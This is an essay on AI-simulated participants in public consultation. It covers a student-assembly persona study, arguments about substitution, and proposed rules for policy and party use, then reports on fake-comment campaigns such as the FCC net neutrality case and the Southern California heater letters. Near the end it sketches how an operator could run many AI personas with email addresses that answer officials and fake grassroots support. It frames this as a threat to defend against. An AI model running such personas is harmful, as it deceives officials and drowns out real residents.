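Reading the arguments of an AI persona that speaks for cleaners may help councillors prepare better questions for the cleaners who come to the meeting, but it may also lead them to conclude that no cleaners need to come.

*Supplementing* means adding a simulated voice to a discussion while still inviting everyone the organisers would otherwise have invited. *Substitution* means using simulated voices instead of inviting the people they represent. *Fabrication* means passing off invented support or opposition as real, as when a bus company sends the council 500 letters under the names of cleaners who didn't write them.

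Unlike fabrication, which always deceives someone, substitution can be done openly, as when a council announces that it consulted six simulated cleaners and no real ones. Substitution is also hard to detect by observing the meeting, because it depends on what the organisers would have done without the simulation. A simulated night-shift cleaner replaces no one if the council would never have invited real ones, but it does replace people if the council used to invite two and has stopped.

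### The Empty Chair study

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried supplementing at a student assembly. The two MIT researchers had watched an earlier assembly in which students had to play people unlike themselves and struggled to do it convincingly. They built a tool to simulate the missing people instead, and named it after a therapy technique in which an empty chair stands for someone absent.

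The assembly brought together 19 undergraduates for three days to recommend how their university could become more sustainable. The organisers paid them but did not select them at random, so most were already keen on the subject. No staff took part. Fulay and Roy thought this lopsided group was a good test because it lacked so many perspectives.

They used the tool in a one-hour session in which four small groups prepared questions for a panel of experts. For the first half hour it only transcribed the discussion. Then each group went through these steps:

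1. A language model, GPT-4o, read the transcript and invented three people whom the assembly's decisions might affect. The prompt required at least one to have little interest in sustainability.
2. The students read out the personas' biographies, which included details such as income, job and political leaning, and chose one persona to explore.
3. The tool displayed what this persona disagreed with and what it found missing from the discussion. The prompt told the model not to be "overly polite or positive".
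4. The students discussed whether to take these concerns into account. The facilitator could also generate a question from the persona, which the group could add to its list for the panel.

Many of the personas were owners of small local businesses or members of the university's facilities staff. One student said that Tony, a business owner, "can't afford to care about it in that regard". Some groups adapted the personas' questions about costs for small businesses and recommended them for the panel. They left out most of the generated questions, and some students found them too general or repetitive.

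The students' average ratings, apparently out of 7, were 6.16 for prompting discussion of missing perspectives, 5.61 for usefulness and 5.42 for the generated questions. They also reported more empathy than before the assembly:

| What students reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy for people with different views on sustainability | 5.47 | 6.11 |
| Empathy for people who disagree with them outright | 4.84 | 5.53 |
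| Ability to hear, understand and respect opposing arguments | 5.37 | 6.00 |
| Belief that people who don't prioritise sustainability harm society | 5.32 | 4.89 |

Fulay and Roy do not credit the tool with these changes. The students had spent the day in other discussions before they used it, and some said that talking to each other had changed their views. The study also had no comparison group, such as students who did an ordinary role-play. And because the exercise was about missing perspectives, students could easily have guessed which answers the researchers would like.

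One student warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and so stifle them. This student wanted the tool to list missing points without inventing people to make them. Other students liked the personas' biographies because they made the concerns feel real, but that realism could also cause a persona to be mistaken for a real participant.

Fulay and Roy acknowledge as a limitation that they did not ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them well. Asking some of them would have been easy. The university's facilities workers were presumably close by, and the student who wanted to hear from a business-owner persona because it seemed to represent "people like my mom" could have phoned their mother.

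### The substitution argument

The student's warning can be developed into an argument:

1. Simulating people is cheaper than recruiting them.
2. Simulations make a decision look inclusive.
3. Organisers respond to cost and to how inclusive a decision looks.
4. So real participation will shrink.

There is good evidence for the first premise, that simulating people costs less than recruiting them, when the simulations are simple. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants in research and product development, including three commercial products. By one proposal's estimate, a language model costs about a thirtieth as much as workers on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. An assembly costs far more per person than an online task, so the saving from simulating one could be larger. But the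 most accurate simulations cost more, because a twin like those in the study by Park and colleagues requires recruiting the person for a two-hour interview.

Some evidence supports the second premise. Eight of the 16 proposals promise more demographic diversity, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) mentions a company that advertises user research "without the users". Researchers can be impressed by appearances too. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) found that early studies often judged simulations by how believable they seemed, for example by asking people whether a human had written the dialogue. None of this shows that the public would accept a simulated cleaner as a way of including cleaners, and cleaners might find it insulting.

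The third premise is the weakest. Fourteen of the proposals mention speed or scale as an advantage and eight mention cost, but what attracts people who propose simulations may not attract councils. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, expect governments to adopt simulations slowly because elected officials worry about decisions that voters can trace back to them. They cite a poll in which only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively. Voters might therefore think worse of a council that consulted a chatbot instead of cleaners than of one that consulted nobody.

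Political parties do much of their research in private, so they have less reason to fear embarrassment. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli and colleagues predict that strategists under pressure will choose simulated focus groups over human ones because they take hours rather than weeks to arrange. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

Even if all three premises are true, participation might not shrink, because simulations could increase demand for it, as cheaper printers increase sales of ink. If a persona helps the council work out what to ask, evening meetings with real cleaners become more useful, and the council may hold more meetings. Agnew and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Novelli and colleagues did not measure whether real participation fell. Researchers could test this by counting how many people councils invite before and after adopting simulations,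 and comparing the change with that in similar councils that don't adopt them.

The argument is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show that participation will fall. Organisers can guard against the risk by deciding, before they open the tool, how many real people to invite.

### What a simulated participant cannot do

Agnew and colleagues raise both practical and intrinsic objections to substitution. The practical objections are that models invent facts, reflect attitudes from the time of their training, represent minority opinions badly and can't supply evidence such as reaction times or facial expressions. Developers may fix some of these problems, and frequent new releases have already made outdated attitudes less of a problem than in 2024. However, the 2026 tests of synthetic samples found that models still represent minority opinions badly.

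The intrinsic objections would apply even to an excellent model. Agnew and colleagues follow Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that participation requires redistributing power to people who lack it. Simulated participants can't refuse to answer, withdraw, complain or report misconduct to a journalist as human participants can, so the people who run the project gain the power that participants lose. Some proposals recommend simulating women, racial minorities or "vulnerable populations" to make data more diverse. Agnew and colleagues point out that these include groups whom researchers have long excluded or exploited, and who would again have no say in the work.

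This objection is convincing for public decisions, where having a say is much of the reason for taking part. It is less convincing when people have nothing to gain from being there. If the council wants to know whether its leaflet is confusing, testing a draft on personas takes little power from anyone. Agnew and colleagues accept that some people may want to give up their role, but want organisers to ask those people first.

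Their other intrinsic objection concerns understanding. When someone in a study picks 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, the researcher interprets the choice partly by imagining being in that person's place. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that wanders into the laboratory and nudges the mouse until the computer registers a 2. The researcher can't count that 2 as a preference, because nobody knows whether the alien has preferences at all. They think researchers are similarly limited in their ability to trade places with a language model.

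One reply is that predictions can be useful without this kind of understanding. As Zhao and colleagues note, a barometer helps predict rain although it doesn't cause it. But the council would need real cleaners' responses to check whether personas predict them reliably. So the objection gives the council a strong reason to keep talking to cleaners, but a weaker one to avoid simulations altogether.

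Six of the 16 proposals give a different reason for substitution, protecting people from harm. Researchers could, for example, test what to say to a suicidal person without putting anyone at risk. Agnew and colleagues concede that the practical flaws don't invalidate this reason. But it rarely applies to councils, because public meetings on subjects such as bus services don't endanger the people who take part.

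### Preconditions for policy

Luo and colleagues would let simulations inform important policies only under three conditions:

- *Officials must not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings.* Developers should check the results against what the group reports about itself, because official records may reflect past discrimination. If they can't, they should leave the group out and say so prominently.
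- *Nobody should simulate a population without its participation.* Members should help choose the scenarios, assumptions and outcomes before anyone builds the model. They should later receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest them. Asking for comments on a finished simulation has only the form of participation.
- *Someone must be accountable.* The public record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it. Whoever commissions it should not control the validation, and the people it affects need a way to challenge it.

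The first condition addresses how a guess can gain authority. Suppose a council reports that simulated cleaners would probably accept the minibus. Next year's consultants may use that estimate as the baseline for their own model, and by then few people will remember that nobody asked the cleaners.

Luo and colleagues also worry about accurate simulations. A government could use an accurate model of immigrants' behaviour to design better housing support, or to find the most effective way of deporting them. Greater accuracy makes the second use more dangerous. This danger is a strong reason for the participation condition, since immigrants may reasonably refuse to help build such a model.

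These conditions would also weaken the substitution argument. If the council has to involve cleaners before simulating them, it can't use the simulation to avoid recruiting them. It might still want a simulation to compare forty timetables without holding a meeting about each one.

Luo and colleagues' proposal is too strict in counting any difference between a model's output and a community's own reports as a failure of the model, because people can misjudge what they will do. If cleaners say they would book the minibus every night and the model predicts that half would often forget, the model may be right. The council should investigate the disagreement, perhaps with a month's trial.

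Luo and colleagues hope voluntary rules can work because few people build or use such simulations for policy. They want developers to publish reports on who built a simulation, how they validated it and how people have used it, including the failures. Voluntary rules may not last as the business grows. Companies such as Simile also have investors to satisfy, which gives them less reason to publicise failures.

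### When parties may use simulated focus groups

Novelli and colleagues offer parties a way to decide when a simulated focus group is acceptable. They first ask what the group is for. If a party wants to learn how voters form and justify their views in conversation, it needs a real focus group, however low the stakes. If it wants to choose between options it has already drafted, such as three slogans, a simulation may help. How closely the simulation must be tied to real people then depends on the damage a wrong answer could do:

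| Stakes | Example | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal brainstorming | Invented personas or simulations built from data |
| Medium | Scheduling events, drafting answers to common questions | Simulations built from data, with corrections from real people |
| High | Paid advertising, targeting voters | Simulations corrected by real people, then live tests before launch |

In an interview with Karpas, Novelli said some decisions, such as whether to join an alliance with another party, are too risky to base on a simulation.

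Novelli and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary party with three campaign messages. Simulated swing voters like message A best but question its credibility, and they show little interest in C. The party then tests its messages on three groups of real voters, who respond most strongly to B and whose doubts about A differ from those of the simulated voters. The party chooses B, simulates an opponent's attacks on it and finds it vulnerable on cost. It revises the message and tests it on another group of real voters before buying advertisements.

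The live groups correct the simulation's ranking of A and B, but it is unclear from the example whether they ever see C. If the simulation was wrong about C, the party may never find out. The party could guard against this with little extra effort by including one rejected message in each live test, which would also show how often its simulations reject messages that real voters like.

Misuse can also come from inside the party. A faction could keep commissioning simulations until one supports its position, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". They recommend that one team commission a simulation and another interpret it, with outside audits when the stakes are high, and that parties never present simulated findings as public opinion. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* shows why a party might be tempted to do so. The pollster tested AI personas during a British general election, and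 after reading statements by local candidates, four out of five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously favoured. Ipsos warned that its personas can't fully replicate people, but a campaign could easily leave that warning out.

Novelli and colleagues would ban three uses outright: simulating another party's voters to design attacks, fine-tuning messages meant to stop people from voting, and optimising disinformation. The last two bans are easy to defend. The first may be too broad, because an attack can be a fair criticism of an opponent's record. Parties can already test such criticism on human focus groups, and it is unclear why they should be banned from testing true criticism on simulated voters.

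Novelli and colleagues also describe how temporary substitution could become permanent. Interpreting a focus group takes practice, such as learning to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm. Staff who work only with simulations for several elections may lose this skill and be unable to regain it in a crisis. Novelli and colleagues admit that a party that never did such research has less to lose and may even gain. Substitution could also become permanent in a council whose officers no longer know any cleaners to call.

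### Millions of fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some online traffic. It received 22 million. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said 18 million of them were fake.

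About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded. Internet providers paid more than $4 million to lead generators, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), but James found no evidence that the providers were directly involved in the fraud or knew about it. In a statement quoted in WBFO's *AG report millions of fake comments submitted during net neutrality repeal* (2021), she said that marketing companies lured people to websites with "freebies", then took their identities and made up responses. On the other side, a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. New York later fined some of the companies that had helped with the industry's campaign, a penalty that Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out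 Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized as far too light.

This happened five years before ChatGPT, so fabrication on a huge scale doesn't require a modern language model. Officials can easily spot a million copies of one letter, but a model can word each letter differently at almost no cost.

### The Southern California letters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to encourage a switch from gas to electric heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. A public affairs consultant had organised the comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns.

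Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff contacted 172 of the people whose names were on the comments. Five replied: two had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about them. One message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

The district rightly considers this check inconclusive. Of the 172 people, at least three and at most 170 did not send the letters in their names. At the same response rate, the district would have to contact about 3,400 people to hear from 100.

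There is also no proof that AI wrote any of the letters. The Los Angeles Times revealed the campaign in an investigation that Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Despite that title, the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI tools in the campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers them. Environmental groups doubted his denial. In February 2026 they asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). When Takemura reported on the case that spring, neither had opened a formal investigation.

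No one can be sure that the letters changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the letters almost certainly influenced it, and the consultant boasted that they had made a "massive difference", but consultants have a commercial reason to exaggerate. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court.

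CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted more than half a million people, so some of the letters may have come from residents who agreed to send them. A letter that a resident approves and sends is the resident's own, even if a chatbot drafted it. The district's staff were right to ask whether people had sent or authorised the letters, because that matters more than whether AI wrote them.

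Takemura describes two similar cases. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a campaign against air-quality rules used Speak4, another company that advertises AI, and ten people said they had never sent the comments that carried their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. CiviClick had helped produce that campaign. It is not known whether AI wrote the messages in either case. Sledge (2026) reports in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* that the surveillance-camera company Flock got help in Knoxville, Tennessee, from a group that uses AI to rally public support. Critics accuse the group of "astroturfing", or faking a grassroots campaign.

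### Invented residents who can write back

The North Carolina commissioners discovered the problem because they wrote to real people. Writing to residents fails as a check if the operator invents the residents as well as the letters. A persona with its own email address could answer a commissioner's questions, mention a sick child and complain about the same pipeline again months later. An operator could run hundreds of these personas together, with some posing as neighbours who gradually come to agree.

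The parts of such a campaign already exist. The Zurich researchers used invented identities on Reddit, and Reddit's own detection missed some of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a survey of public attitudes, lists fake posts from a candidate's apparent supporters as one way campaigns use AI. It measured whether people worried about this and thought it broke campaign norms, so it can't show how common coordinated personas are or how well they work.

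California's 2019 Bot Act requires operators to disclose that an account is automated if they use it to influence people politically. A disclosure rule does little against an operator who is willing to forge letters, so officials also need ways to check who is writing to them. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal for comments. Requiring proof of identity would block many comments from invented residents, but it would also discourage some real residents, such as those who fear the authorities or have little time after a night shift.

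Officials could instead give no weight to the number of letters and consider only the arguments in them. An operator would then gain nothing by sending the same objection 20,000 times, and nobody would have to prove their identity before commenting. To learn how many people shared the objection, officials could survey a random sample of residents. This approach would also protect Ana, whose genuine email about the 4.40 might otherwise go unread because the council assumed a machine wrote it.
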